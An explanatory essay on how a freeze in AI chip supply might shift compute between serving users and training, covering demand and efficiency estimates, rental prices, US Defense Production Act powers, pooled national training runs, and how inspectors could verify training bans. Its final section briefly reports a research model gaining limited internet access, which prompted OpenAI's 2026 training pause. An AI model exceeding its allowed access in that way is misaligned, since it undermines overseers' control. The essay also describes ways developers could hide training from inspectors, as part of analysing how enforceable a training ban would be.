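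Epoch AI also looked at heavy users such as Meta, whose 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI converts this to about a million output tokens per person per day. The figure shows how much demand would grow if other companies caught up, but not how quickly they would. About 47 percent of software developers in a 2025 survey already used AI every day, so the number of daily users in that profession could only roughly double. After that, growth would have to come from heavier use or from other kinds of work.

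In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Evans attributes the shortage of early 2026 to software development alone, which he calls a small field. He argues that if a consumer product that needed as much computation caught on with hundreds of millions of people, the existing infrastructure could not support it at any price. So d could fall quickly as programmers' use levels off, or jump when another use becomes popular.

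Revenue growth may be a better guide to d than token growth. If the elasticity of demand is 1, a price cut increases use just enough to leave revenue unchanged, so revenue grows only when demand at a given price grows. If the elasticity is higher, falling prices also raise revenue, so revenue growth overstates d.

On this measure, demand for Anthropic's models slowed sharply during 2026. The table converts each period's growth to an annual rate and assumes that e is 3 and that half the fleet serves users at the start.

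| Period in 2026 | Growth at an annual rate | d/e | Time until serving needs the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 80-fold | 27 | 11 weeks |
| Second quarter | about 36-fold | 12 | 3 months |
| Third quarter | 4.6-fold | 1.5 | 20 months |
| Mid-August to end of October | 2.3-fold | 0.8 | never |

The first row uses Amodei's figure for revenue and usage, and the others use reported revenue. The last row is the least precise, because it compares the average for the third quarter with the annual rate that Anthropic reported for the end of October. An 80-fold annual rate was also unlikely to last a year. But the same developer would have faced very different pressures depending on when deliveries stopped. If they had stopped in spring, it would have had to raise prices or take chips from research almost at once, whereas by autumn efficiency might have kept up with demand.

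Anthropic's revenue growth probably slowed partly because customers went to a competitor. But OpenAI's revenue grew at an annual rate of about 2.6-fold between January and late August, so there is little sign of tenfold growth there. For the leading developers together, a d of 3 to 5 seems more realistic for late 2026 than 10.

A freeze would probably lower d further. The surge early in the year followed a large improvement in coding agents, and such improvements would come more slowly without new chips. But companies that hadn't yet adopted existing models would still add to demand for some time.

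### What installed chips could still gain

Epoch AI's best-known figures for growth in output can't be used as values for e. Its estimate that the world's inference capacity grows 3.4-fold a year assumes a fixed model and reflects growth in chips' total computing power. A freeze would end that growth once companies had installed the chips they already had.

The same is true of the later figure of 4.6-fold for agents, which Li calculated from chip sales and an index of chip performance. The index compares hardware (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*), so a fleet with no new chips would get none of this growth.

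With the stock of chips fixed, the remaining efficiency gains come from progress in software and in the models themselves. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured this progress through prices. It multiplied the lowest prices for each model's tokens between April 2024 and October 2025 by the number of tokens the model needed to complete a benchmark. This gave the cost of reaching a given score, including the extra tokens that reasoning models write. For the models that offered the best combination of price and score, that cost fell five- to tenfold a year.

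Part of this fall came from cheaper hardware and from competition. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host and which should therefore sell for close to what they cost to run. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year. This is the most direct estimate of e, but it is an average, and the rates varied widely. On a test of difficult science questions, before any adjustment for hardware or competition, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

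Prices fell faster in newer data. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given score fell 13-fold a year across five benchmarks. In their most striking example, the price of scoring 75 percent on the science test fell from 30 cents a question to a small fraction of a cent in under 18 months.

These price declines partly reflect cheaper hardware and shrinking profit margins. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium when they first reach a new level of performance, which would explain why the price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The later rate is probably closer to the rate at which costs fall.

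The hardware part can be approximately removed using Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, an improvement of about 1.5-fold a year.

| Evidence | Reported change | Annual gain without new hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, open-weight models | about 3-fold a year after adjustment | 3 |
| Roodman and Bye, all ages | 13-fold a year | 9, including lower margins |
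| Roodman and Bye, two years after a score is first reached | 4.7-fold a year | 3 |
| Energy measurements that Gundlach and colleagues cite | 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025 | 1.8 |
| Token traffic compared with Epoch AI's inference capacity | 10-fold against 3.4-fold a year | 3 |

The energy measurements show a 3.1-fold gain over two years, which is only about 1.8-fold a year, though Gundlach and colleagues present them as support for their estimate of threefold a year. The last row is based on providers having processed ten times as many tokens with roughly 3.4 times the capacity. They must have got about three times as many tokens from each unit of capacity, or used chips that had been idle or doing other work. Some of that gain could have come from smaller models of lower quality, so this row is weak evidence by itself.

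An e of about 3 is therefore reasonable for the first year of a freeze, though anything from 2 to 4 is plausible. It would be harder to sustain after that, because some of the gains can happen only once.

The limit on efficiency gains is clearest in serving software. Epoch AI estimates that chips serving a large model reach about 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak memory speed. For a given model and way of generating text, perfect software could therefore raise output at most 1.5-fold where arithmetic is the bottleneck and 3.3-fold where memory is. These are limits on the total gain, however many years it takes. Methods that reduce the work required can raise output further. Speculative decoding, for example, raises it 1.6- to 2-fold, but most large providers probably use it already.

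Lower precision has a similar limit. Storing a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the data a chip has to read for each step. Developers can't repeat this many times, because two more halvings would leave one bit per weight. Older chips also gain less. An H100 can store 4-bit weights but can't do 4-bit arithmetic.

Smaller models of equal quality could provide gains for longer, though current models may already be far smaller than the size that makes the best use of training compute. A developer also needs chips to find and train the smaller models, so e depends partly on how it divides its chips. If it stopped its experiments to make room for one large training run, its serving efficiency would grow more slowly, and it might need more serving chips a year later than if it had kept experimenting. This drawback would be smaller if the developer used the new model to train smaller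 ones.

In recent years, customers have used up much of the gain from efficiency by moving to better models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose, even though the price of reaching any given score fell steeply, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Efficiency frees chips only if customers stay with the quality they already have. Better models would come out less often in a freeze, so a larger share of the gain would go to freeing chips than in the past.

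Both factors would probably shrink over time, and which one is larger could change. Suppose d is 4.6 in the first year, 2.3 in the second and 1.5 in the third, while e is 3 in the first year and 2 in the next two. Serving would then need 77 percent of the fleet after one year, 88 percent after two and 66 percent after three. The values for the second and third years are invented, but a developer in a similar position would have the fewest chips to spare for a large training run in the second year, and might do better to start one immediately or wait.

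### What the rental market did in 2026

Rents show how scarce chips are relative to demand. They rose by about 30 percent between January and May 2026, rose again in the autumn, and began to fall in November.

Most of the evidence for the fall comes from a note that SemiAnalysis sent its clients on 24 November. The Taiwanese daily 自由時報 reported that Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's Nvidia H200 chips (*SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200*, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported only that Anthropic might not renew (*马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”*, 2026). SpaceX was already offering the chips to other customers for early 2027 at about $5 an hour each.

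SpaceX had also cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers were paying. SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, reprinted a Chinese financial news report with figures from Ornn, a company that tracks actual rental deals:

| Nvidia chip | Rent per hour in late November | Fall from peak | Date of peak |
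|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $6.53 | 16% | 11 November |
| B200 | $9.07 | 8.8% | 8 November |
| B300 | $10.87 | 24% | mid-October |

Elon Musk confirmed part of this. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), he wrote that rents were falling for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer, but that tightly connected clusters were becoming more expensive and SpaceX's average rent was rising. Musk has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, renters were paying a growing premium for chips that can join a large training run.

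There is some evidence of spare capacity. Brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). Those start-ups had apparently committed to more chips than they could use. EconoTimes also reported Sam Altman's remark that chipmakers were projecting more chips than OpenAI expected to use, though that concerns future supply.

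Anthropic's decision looks more like a change of supplier. At $5 an hour, 50,000 chips would cost about $180 million a month, only 6 percent of the $3.1 billion a month Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX from December. The H200 is also an older chip, and Anthropic has large commitments elsewhere. 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic executives told analysts in November that the SpaceX agreement would not continue past the middle of 2027. Musk replied that Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted much more. Neither statement is conclusive, because both sides have reasons to appear less dependent on the other than they are.

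Most of the other pressure on rents also came from chips changing hands or chips that had yet to arrive. In the newsletter article *AI*, Parekh (2026) quotes a JPMorgan forecast that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. A new American rule against Chinese companies using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres was also expected to free some of those chips for others. SpaceX had short leases and new hardware on the way, so it had good reason to find customers for its older chips before the competition arrived.

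Even after the fall, B200 rents were 48 percent higher than in late August, by Parekh's account. An owner who expects plentiful chips next year will accept a lower rent now, so the fall does not show that efficiency had overtaken demand. A freeze would remove that expectation, and rents would probably jump on the day it began, before d or e had changed.

### How price would balance the market

If demand outgrew efficiency and developers kept the same number of chips on serving, they would have to raise prices or keep people waiting. With a constant elasticity, the price that makes demand fit is:

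price after one year = price now × (d/e)^(1/elasticity)

If demand at a constant price grew 10-fold in a year and efficiency grew 3-fold, the price would rise 3.3-fold with an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 2, it would rise only 1.8-fold, because more customers would stop buying as it rose. If demand grew 3-fold and efficiency 4-fold, the price would fall by 25 percent with an elasticity of 1 or 13 percent with an elasticity of 2, and a developer could take chips out of serving instead of cutting its price.

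Cutting the price would use up the chips that efficiency had freed. If a developer made its service four times as efficient and charged a quarter as much, then with an elasticity of 1 the lower price would lead customers to use four times as much. Any other growth in demand would require as many extra chips as if efficiency had not improved. With d at 3, the developer would need three times as many serving chips a year later, compared with three quarters as many at the old price. Something like this may have happened in the autumn of 2026. Parekh reports that Anthropic's token prices fell by 49 percent from late August while rents for the B200 rose. New customers and better models could also explain the higher rents, but cheaper tokens clearly did not leave chips idle.

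If the stock of chips were frozen, a developer whose fleet was fully used would have little reason to cut prices. Greater efficiency would let each serving chip answer more requests at the same price, so the developer would give up more revenue by moving that chip to training. Efficiency would reduce this lost revenue only once demand no longer filled the fleet.

Evans places the price of a token between the seller's cost of producing it and its value to the buyer. In an ordinary market, new chips pull the price towards the seller's cost. In a freeze with growing demand, the price would move towards the buyer's value, and the buyers with the least valuable uses would drop out first. Evans compares the shortage with the surge in mobile data about 15 years ago, when networks rushed to add capacity and changed how they charged. In a freeze, AI developers could change how they charge but could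 not add capacity.

Small companies that rent chips would be among the first to struggle. Before SpaceX's cut, they were paying around 40 percent more per chip than its largest customers to get any chips at all. If a start-up's product earns $8 an hour per chip and its lease comes up for renewal at $10, it has to give up the chips, and a developer that can earn $15 takes them. Companies with long leases would keep their chips until those leases ended, so access would shrink in steps.

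Chip owners would also cut their own weaker products. SpaceX was already doing this while it could still buy more chips. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company sidelined internal projects such as its image generator, Grok Imagine, and that Musk warned its engineers they could be fired for wasting GPUs. Anthropic and Google were paying billions for the same capacity.

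Ordinary users might lose less than the rise in prices suggests. They would move to smaller models, which Epoch AI expects to match today's largest ones soon. Some simple tasks could move off the AI chips altogether, since Evans notes that small models on phones already handle them. But this depends on developers continuing to improve small models. If developers put their research chips into one large training run or into serving their best customers, ordinary users' models would improve much more slowly.

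## Whether governments would force chips from one use to another

Until now, developers have decided how to divide their chips. A government could overrule them by diverting chips from serving users to a national training run, or by forbidding large training runs and letting the chips continue to serve users. Its choice would probably depend on why deliveries stopped. In a war around Taiwan, it would want the chips for military purposes. If governments had agreed to stop deliveries because they feared more powerful AI, forcing a training run would defeat the purpose, and limiting training would be a more natural next step.

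### How an American priority order would work

The Defense Production Act, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War, lets the President make a company fill certain orders before all others. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities among users.

To give a programme such as a national training run priority for AI chips under the Defense Production Act, the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security would first have to decide in writing that it was necessary or appropriate for national defence. An agency would then order chip time from a cloud company and attach a rating. Orders rated DO take priority over unrated orders, and orders rated DX take priority over both (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, a report for Congress). The Defense Department uses these ratings routinely, on virtually all its eligible contracts.

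The government has to pay for what it orders, but the company may not charge more than it does for comparable orders. The Act also protects the company from claims for damages by customers whose orders it had to delay. If Amazon had to hand over chips that Anthropic was renting, the government would pay Amazon the usual rent, and Anthropic and its users would bear most of the loss.

The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for a service it doesn't perform, as Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. They also excuse a company from supplying things it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. A cloud company that rents out chips would find it hard to refuse an order, while a company that used all its chips for its own products would have a better case. The department can override these exceptions.

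A government that took the chips would still need people who knew how to use them. It couldn't use the Act to force individual engineers to work on a training run, because the Act excludes contracts of employment.

The allocation power goes further than the priority power but has been tested less. The President could, for example, order every cloud company to reserve a fifth of its chips for the government. In the Korean War, the government used this power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. Neenan and Nicastro write that no President has taken an allocation action since the Cold War ended, but the official report they cite dates from 2019. Rozenshtein points out that both the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies during the pandemic.

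Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that meeting defence needs in any other way would threaten to disrupt the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats these findings as a condition for using Title I, the part of the Act that contains both powers. The statute requires them only for controlling the civilian market, and only for a "material". Government lawyers could argue that no findings are needed for chip time in a data centre because it is a service. In a freeze, the President could probably make the findings anyway.

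A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime, though the maximum fine is only $10,000. Its executives would care more about a possible year in prison and a court order to comply.

At the start of December 2026, the Act's main powers were due to expire on 11 December unless Congress extended them again. Congress had let most of the Act lapse in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. It later extended the Act to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A stopgap spending law then moved the date to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). President Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

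If the Defense Production Act lapsed, agencies could not issue new rated contracts. The law firm Haynes Boone thinks they could arguably still place rated orders under framework contracts that already have a rating (*Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*). If the Pentagon's cloud contracts already have one, the Pentagon would still have one way to get access to the chips.

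A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 would extend the Act to 2031 but restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That would make a peacetime order for chips harder to issue, but a President at war over Taiwan would readily declare an emergency.

### Why the government could not simply seize the chips

Putting government orders first is different from confiscating chips. The original Defense Production Act also gave the government power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

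The Supreme Court's decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* would be an obstacle to a President who seized data centres anyway. In April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened to cut off steel during the Korean War. The Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do so. Congress had passed laws for taking property in an emergency, including the requisition part of the Defense Production Act, but Truman had not used their procedures. Without that part of the Act, a seizure of chips would have even less legal support. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which is still in force, lets the President take over plants that refuse certain military orders, but Congress wrote it for factories, and its application to data centres is untested.

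The Fifth Amendment also bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Courts normally base compensation on market value. For chips, that would be roughly their rental price, which is well below what Anthropic earns from its average serving chip.

Developers that rent chips might get no compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steel company's output during the First World War, and a customer lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, so it owed the customer no compensation. But in *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the government diverted water that a paper mill had a right to use, and the Court required the government to compensate the mill. A developer that leases the whole of a specific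 data centre, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, could argue that its position is like the paper mill's. A developer that buys chip-hours from a large cloud service is in a position more like the steel customer's.

### The threat against Anthropic

The Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in 2026. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms for using Anthropic's models. Officials said they might otherwise invoke the Act or declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (Bloomberg, 2026). Fortune (2026) gave the deadline as 5:01 p.m. and noted that the Associated Press had confirmed Axios's account of it.

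Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. When the deadline passed, the Pentagon carried out its other threat and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation*, an anonymous document that argues against the decision, gives the date as 27 February. No order under the Act has become public.

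The episode is good evidence that an administration would threaten a leading developer with the Act, but poor evidence that it would take chips from users for training. The Pentagon wanted to run a finished model without Anthropic's restrictions. Running a finished model is inference, so a priority order would have moved Anthropic's chips from civilian users to military ones.

Rozenshtein's analysis suggests that training would also be harder to compel. The government has a well-established right to have its orders for an existing product filled first, but its power to make a company create a product the company doesn't sell is doubtful. Rozenshtein raises this doubt about a demand that Anthropic retrain Claude without its safeguards, and it would also apply to an order that a developer train a new national model. Renting chips is an ordinary service, so the government could probably get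 the hardware more easily than the training run.

The government might not need to win in court to change a company's behaviour. Rozenshtein notes that a credible threat can be enough, and that other leading AI companies had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

### What rated orders displaced in the pandemic

The government used Title I at least 73 times in its Covid-19 response between March 2020 and September 2021, according to a count cited by Neenan and Nicastro. People with thyroid eye disease, a rare condition that can damage sight, suffered one of the best-documented losses.

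Horizon Therapeutics sold Tepezza, the only approved drug for the disease, and Catalent, a contract manufacturer, made it. In December 2020, Horizon announced that Catalent had cancelled production slots for the drug because it had to fill rated orders for Covid vaccines. Patients need eight infusions three weeks apart, so the shortage interrupted some treatments and delayed others. Horizon's reported sales of Tepezza fell from about $344 million in the last quarter of 2020 to about $2 million in the first quarter of 2021.

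Supply resumed in the spring of 2021, after regulators let Horizon make more of the drug in each batch, and sales soon passed their earlier level. Patients had no alternative drug. If the government took a developer's chips during a freeze, the developer's users might also return, because rivals would have no spare chips to serve them.

In this case, the priority order went to a factory, and whoever had booked that factory's time lost it. Nobody in government had to decide that thyroid patients mattered less than vaccines. A large order to one cloud company could likewise badly disrupt service for one developer's users and leave another's unaffected, unless the government used allocation to spread the burden.

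### How large a pooled run could be

Proposals for a national AI project usually follow the model of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China made such a programme its top recommendation. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, predicted that the US government would seriously consider one around 2026 or 2027.

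Berg and Ho (2025) estimated in Epoch AI's *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that a pooled American project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest run when they wrote.

Berg and Ho calculated this in two ways. In the first, the country spends $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of GDP as NASA's budget at the height of the Apollo programme. A fifth of the money goes to things other than hardware, and each dollar buys 30 percent more computing power every year. If all the chips work on a single training run for 100 days at 40 percent utilisation, using 8-bit arithmetic, they perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The second calculation extends the trend in Nvidia's sales and assumes the project has 27 million H100-equivalents, for which they report about 3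 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Berg and Ho also checked whether there would be enough electricity. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average but less than the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity already planned for 2027. They assumed the government could speed up the work with the Defense Production Act and requisition nearby power plants. The Act allows the government to get priority for equipment, but its general requisition power ended in 1953.

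Most of the growth in this estimate comes from new chips, so a freeze would rule out much of it. In a more relevant note, Berg and Ho write that pooling existing compute under one organisation would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, which they consider equivalent to about a year of ordinary growth.

The table applies the earlier formula to different pools of chips, with 16-bit arithmetic, 30 percent utilisation and a 90-day run. The last column compares a run on each pool with one on OpenAI's own R&D chips, assuming all five leading developers split their chips evenly between R&D and serving.

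| Pool | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Multiple of OpenAI's R&D run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's R&D chips, end of 2025 | 0.85 million | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 1 |
| R&D chips of the five leading developers | 3.05 million | 7.0 × 10²⁷ | 3.6 |
| All chips of the five leading developers | 6.1 million | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 7.2 |
| Running chips of the five hyperscalers | 11.4 million | 2.6 × 10²⁸ | 13 |
| Berg and Ho's project, end of 2027 | 27 million | 6.2 × 10²⁸ | 32 |

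The second row matters most for users because a government could more than triple the size of the largest training run by stopping the five developers' research, without taking any chips that serve the public. Taking their serving chips as well would only double it again.

The final row is lower than Berg and Ho's estimate because their assumptions about time, utilisation and arithmetic together triple the result. Their chip count no longer looks extreme, though. If the world's stock reached 52 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and the hyperscalers kept their 71 percent share and had the same proportion of their chips running as a year earlier, they would have 22 to 30 million in operation. A freeze at the end of 2026 might leave roughly as many chips to pool as Berg and Ho expected for a year later. Many would be abroad, and even those in the United States would be too scattered to pretrain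 one model without new links between sites.

### Powers in China and Europe

China's government can influence companies without anything as formal as a rated order. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had begun to intervene in how SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, distributed its scarce output, giving priority to Huawei. Reuters reported the same month that Beijing had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips.

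The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that government officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei's chips. The training ran into persistent technical problems, so despite this encouragement, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference.

China also has stronger powers under its National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, which lets the state requisition civilian resources, with compensation, after it orders mobilisation. The known cases so far concern who gets which chips, and none shows officials ordering a company to move chips from serving users to training.

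The European Union's powers are narrower. Under the European Chips Act of 2023, member states can declare a supply crisis if the European Commission proposes it. The Commission may then require certain chipmakers to fill orders for critical sectors first, at a fair price. The requirement applies to factories with a special status under the Act and to companies that accepted the condition in return for public money. The Act gives the Commission no power over chips already running in a data centre, so it would be of little use in a freeze.

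National laws can go further. In September 2025, the Dutch government used the 1952 Goods Availability Act to take control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers ran short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. A government that took over rented AI chips with foreign owners or customers could face similar retaliation.

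### Would a government take chips for training?

The main argument that governments would force chips from serving users to training is military rivalry. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that superintelligence could give whoever built it an unmatched strategic advantage, and that American laboratories are too exposed to Chinese espionage. An American President who believed this would consider lost chatbot subscriptions minor by comparison. The argument would be stronger if every country were short of chips, because no government could get ahead by buying more, and pooling existing chips would be the fastest way to a much larger training run.

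American presidents also invoke the Act readily. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have made the Act a general-purpose tool for subsidising favoured industries. In October 2026, for example, President Trump announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). But such payments are meant to increase supply, and they offend few voters, whereas forcing chips from one use to another would take them away from people who are using them.

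*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts that AI may become essential to military competition, but disputes that the state would therefore have to take over research and data centres. Governments have often obtained military technology through contracts. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for scientific AI that he compared to the Manhattan Project. It relies on government supercomputers and agreements with companies.

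The government could also afford to rent the chips. Renting the five developers' R&D chips, about 3 million H100-equivalents, for 90 days would cost $19 billion to $29 billion at the $3 to $4.50 an hour that SpaceX's large customers paid. For comparison, the Defense Department's 2027 budget request included $30.4 billion for programmes under the Act. Such a large order would push rents up, and developers might refuse to give up research they considered vital. But the government has to pay the ordinary price even for a rated order, so compulsion would mainly get it the chips faster and more reliably.

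A government would also need many chips to run finished models for soldiers, intelligence analysts and civil servants, who would not benefit from a new training run for months. Businesses would lose output as their access shrank, and people who use AI every day would notice. In a war, a government would probably claim chips for its own inference first, because that need is immediate and the law is clearest for that use. If it wanted chips for training, it would have good reason to take them from research and disrupt service to the public as little as possible. A forced transfer from users to training seems likely only if leaders believed that one larger run could decide a conflict and that developers would not do it for money.

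### Stopping training while serving continues

Governments could instead limit training. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and urging governments to impose a moratorium if they did not agree. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and put large groups of chips under supervision, but would let people keep using existing models.

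That limit is very low. About 430 H100s running at 30 percent utilisation could reach it in 90 days, and Reflection's Beam used three times that much compute for pretraining alone.

A higher cap on the compute for each run might free almost no chips for users. Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run, OpenAI could have used the R&D chips it had at the end of 2025 to complete 20 maximum-size runs in 90 days, or it could have spent all that compute on smaller experiments. To move chips into serving, a rule would have to limit a developer's total R&D compute.

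If a rule did end R&D at a developer that splits its chips evenly between R&D and serving, the developer's serving capacity would double. At the growth rates of the third quarter of 2026, demand would use up the extra capacity in about 20 months. Until then, the developer could cut prices, relax its usage limits or let its models reason for longer.

Developers might resist such a rule less than they would resist losing chips, because government inspectors could assure each that its rivals had stopped too. Competitors that agreed on their own to stop could break antitrust law, but section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence if they act under an approved voluntary agreement. The President must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes, and the Attorney General must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition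 would reasonably work. Trump made such a finding about munitions and supply chains on 11 June 2026, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Section 708 doesn't expire with the rest of the Act.

A training cap would also cost the government less in compensation. Under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), courts weigh a rule's economic damage, owners' reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. A chip barred from training can still earn money by serving users, so its owner would have a weak claim. But a compulsory cap would probably need a new statute, because the Act's priority powers are for getting work done, and using them to forbid work would be hard to defend. The Act's information-gathering power is more useful. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers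 report on large training runs, though Trump later revoked the order.

### How inspectors might tell training from inference

Pretraining leaves a physical sign in a data centre's power use, which rises and falls as thousands of chips exchange data and pause together. Meta reported in 2024 that these changes could swing a data centre's power draw by tens of megawatts during the training of its Llama 3 model. Power use for serving follows the working day more closely. A developer could hide the swings by giving chips pointless work during pauses, as some already do to protect the electricity supply.

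The network is harder to disguise. At the rate Epoch AI estimated for short requests, a rack of 72 chips handles about 3.6 million tokens a second, or about 0.1 gigabits a second of text at four bytes per token. Each rack that pretrained Beam had 28,800 gigabits a second of bandwidth to other racks. Inspectors could disconnect most of those links and leave enough for chat, though services that send images or spread one model across several racks would work less well.

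Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed in 2024 that manufacturers build a similar limit into chips, so that each chip could communicate quickly only with a fixed group of others. Under a freeze, there would be no new chips to build the limit into, so inspectors would have to rely on cables, switches and visits.

Reinforcement learning makes all these tests less reliable, because chips that generate rollouts look much like chips that serve users. In Beam's case, only 1,920 chips, equal to about 4,400 H100s, did the learning. That is less than 0.01% of the 52 million H100-equivalents estimated for the end of 2026, so a determined developer might be able to hide them.

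Inspectors could check the model instead of the traffic. If a developer had to deposit a copy of the model it serves, inspectors could rerun a random sample of past requests on the copy and compare the answers. During reinforcement learning, the chips that generate attempts repeatedly receive new weights, so their answers would stop matching the copy's. But a developer could generate attempts with the approved model, save them and train on them elsewhere. To catch that, inspectors would have to find the chips doing the training or establish which requests came from real customers, and customers would object to strangers reading their requests.

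A ban on large pretraining runs therefore looks enforceable at known data centres. Governments would find it much harder to check compliance with a ban on all further training while the same chips kept running models for the public.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily paused some training in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. This second pause did not apply to ChatGPT. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that frontier training had since resumed without live internet access, and that a central system could now halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

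Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also suspended the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

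If Nesov's guess about the next model is right, the delay left about 650,000 H100-equivalents free for six weeks. At rents of $3 to $4.50 an hour, that time was worth $2 billion to $2.9 billion. Anthropic could use it for research or for customers. Smaller-scale research continued, so experiments probably took up much of it. Neither company's pause is evidence that idle training chips move to users. Both pauses were also short, and chip deliveries continued.

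The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled the training delay in December. Its median estimate was that postponing training by at least six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7 percent of the postponement. That is plausible if most progress comes from experiments, which Anthropic did not stop. A government that wanted to delay progress by about as long as its ban lasted would therefore also have to restrict research compute, including the small runs and rollouts that inspectors would find hardest to detect.
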